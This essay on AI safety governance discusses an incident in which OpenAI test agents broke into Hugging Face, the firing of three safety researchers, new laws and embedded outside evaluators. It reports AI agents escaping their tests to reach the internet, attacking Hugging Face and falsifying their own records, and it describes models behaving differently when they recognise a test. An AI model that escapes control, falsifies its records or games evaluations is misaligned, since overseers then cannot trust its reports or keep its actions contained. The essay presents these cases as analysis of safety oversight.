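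OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare incident 30 days after discovering it. That is twice California's ordinary limit and six times the European limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, though neither law clearly covered the incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit for the incidents it covers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, says the company's risk processes cover released models and "in some cases" internal ones, where the danger is that a model will get around oversight. After an incident, response teams must look for the root cause and then work on longer-term solutions, but a review to record the lessons is optional. OpenAI also considers whether to contact outsiders when the law does not require it, but it does not commit to warning other developers that run similar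 tests.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. An employee who goes to an outside evaluator instead has no clear protection under this law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

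Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and talking to METR had been his job. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

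OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. The company denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

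Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. The firings could discourage reporting even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Wang wrote that her former colleagues would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. Fort Detrick's safety staff eventually promised not to punish people for what they reported. OpenAI legitimately needs to protect confidential information, but its staff need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator.

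### Skilled staff without a settled theory

AI developers employ many of the people who know most about how models fail. Korbak and Balesni, for example, led an influential paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. It is harder to find out whether companies listen to them. There appears to be no public survey of safety attitudes at AI developers like the one covering 63 American nuclear plant sites.

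A petition gives a rough idea of how many employees are worried. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a call for the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8–10% of staff at frontier developers. Many employees are evidently willing to criticise the industry in public, but we cannot tell from the petition whether an engineer on call at night would stop a test. Departures are also hard to interpret. An Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face break-in and gave dire warnings about AI, but most of his colleagues stayed, and their reasons are unknown.

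Nobody has a settled theory of how AI models fail. Savannah River's engineers could predict when the P-reactor should become critical, so a missed prediction was a warning. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether an agent will try to escape from a test, so they have to run many tests and watch what happens, much as Wedum's staff did with blenders and pipettes.

Detrick's staff learned a lot from that approach, but it works only if staff can see what they are measuring. OpenAI still describes most of its risk levels for losing control of a model as exploratory. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face agents, later acknowledged a lack of "good approaches" for understanding what groups of agents are doing and why. The three had so much material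 that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose findings were often wrong or overconfident.

Models' written reasoning is one of the best available sources of warning. Korbak said he had spent months raising concerns that developers were losing the ability to monitor that reasoning. If he is right, staff may find it harder to notice problems just as models become more capable.

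### What outsiders can see and compel

| Law, case or agreement | What outsiders can see | What they can compel | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | documents and models, on request | changes to a model, its withdrawal from the market, and fines | fining powers in force since August |
| California's SB 53 | incident reports and summaries of internal risks | civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | in force since January |
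| California's suit against OpenAI | internal records, if the court orders disclosure | changes in practice, penalties and surrender of profits, if the state wins | filed on 16 November |
| New York's RAISE Act | incident reports within 72 hours | civil penalties | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | results of independent audits | audits | audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | what companies choose to show their assessors | nothing by law | signed in September |
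| METR at Anthropic | nearly everything that the company's risk staff see | nothing, but METR can publish | under way since October |
| OpenAI's four assessors | selected models, records and staff | nothing, but they can publish within limits | pilots starting or under way |

The European Commission can impose the largest fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the Commission's powers are new, and there is little record of how it uses them.

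None of these arrangements gives an outside inspector routine power to halt training, like the CDC's power to halt laboratory work at Fort Detrick. The EU can keep a model off its market, but a developer could still train and use it in California. Outsiders therefore have the least leverage during training and testing, when the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

California's lawsuit could reach that stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state is seeking better monitoring and secure testing, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Bonta says there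 were 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so a court order would probably matter much more than the money. The case could also force OpenAI to hand over internal records about why staff let the tests continue.

Bonta blames the break-in on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had identified, and pointed to its technical reports, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards.

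OpenAI has a fair point about disclosure, since much of the public evidence against it comes from its own reports, some of which it published without a clear legal duty to do so. If its competitors look safer only because they have searched their records less thoroughly, punishing OpenAI could lead developers to stop looking for incidents. But OpenAI disclosed several incidents months after discovering them, and it chose what to publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, makes the same criticism of the whole industry, where developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A clear reporting law would help because companies would no longer look worse for being open.

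OpenAI now says voluntary action is not enough. Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed two California bills on independent checks. One would set up a process for recognising qualified AI assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

### Evaluators by invitation

Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October. They received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

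This is a big change from METR's earlier reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, the evaluators saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone inside the company may come across a problem that nobody thought to mention, without having to know what to ask, as someone relying on the company's answers must.

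METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators at the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Inspectors with security clearances solved a similar problem at the US weapons plants.

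OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced pilots with four organisations, on narrower terms.

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert oversight during training, testing and internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
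- **METR** will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate assessment of its monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and other misaligned behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it will be working more as a contractor than as an inspector.

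Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether they get any additional access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings. The public will therefore learn least about the kind of model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and the six-week pilot was due to start only in early December.

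According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose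 credible assessors, but he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

The dispute over Slack matters because OpenAI's leaders apparently did not understand in July what some of their staff had known since May about the agents' message board. An evaluator who could read staff discussions would have had a better chance of noticing this gap than one who saw only selected models and test results.

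Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo has an interest in more work for evaluators, but the dates of the incidents support its argument. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access than this from OpenAI, which shows that evaluators have little bargaining power when the company decides whom to let in.

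### Where the comparison breaks down

The Navy could order every submarine yard to follow the same certification rules, but no AI developer can give its competitors such an order. A developer that stops work risks losing customers, staff and investors to those that continue. Competition can also help, because a competitor may find a fault or copy a fix, but only if the companies tell each other about their incidents.

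AI developers are also less closed than the older programs. Millions of people use their released models and outside researchers can test them, whereas nobody outside the Soviet nuclear industry could test an RBMK's control rods. The historical comparison applies best to unreleased models and the systems used to train and test them.

AI development also moves faster. The Soviet Union took 29 months to limit its control rods after a clear warning. In that time, an AI developer may replace its best model several times. Each replacement is a chance to build in a fix, and the developer can update every copy of a program much faster than a shipyard can replace pipes. But a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. Naval Reactors accumulated thousands of reactor-years with designs that changed slowly, while an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has learned how it fails.

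Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has no real counterpart in the older programs. Thresher's brazed joints could pass a pressure test and fail later, but being tested did not make them perform better. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of testing and oversight affects how models behave. A model that passes every test may therefore still be unsafe in use, which is a strong reason to examine what models do during real internal work, as Apollo's pilot will.

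Wedum had no record of how most laboratory infections happened, but an AI developer can keep a transcript of everything an agent does and run the same test again. This advantage depends on agents not falsifying their records, and some of the Hugging Face agents falsified theirs.

### Proposals from nuclear power and aviation

The best-developed proposal is the safety case, long used in nuclear power and other hazardous industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

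If OpenAI had written such a case before the July tests, it would have had to argue that its controls would contain its agents. It could not have argued that the agents were unable to attack anyone, because the tests measured how well they could attack. A reviewer could have asked how agents had reached the internet in May and what had changed since, and the tests should not have run unless OpenAI had a good answer.

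Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. Portsmouth's officers had reasoned the same way about Thresher's joints. A developer that writes and approves its own safety case could easily repeat this mistake, so the reviewer needs to be independent as well as skilled.

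AI developers could also borrow incident reporting from other industries. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, drawing on transport and other industries. Voluntary reports matter because a narrow legal definition of an incident, like the one in SB 53, misses precursors that harm nobody. American pilots can report such events confidentially to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Through a similar system for AI, Anthropic and Google could have learned in May that agents at another company were escaping from their tests, without learning which company it was.

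Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently inside large banks. The NRC similarly keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and they can walk through the plant and talk to operators on any day. But the NRC chooses these inspectors, and a power company cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings.
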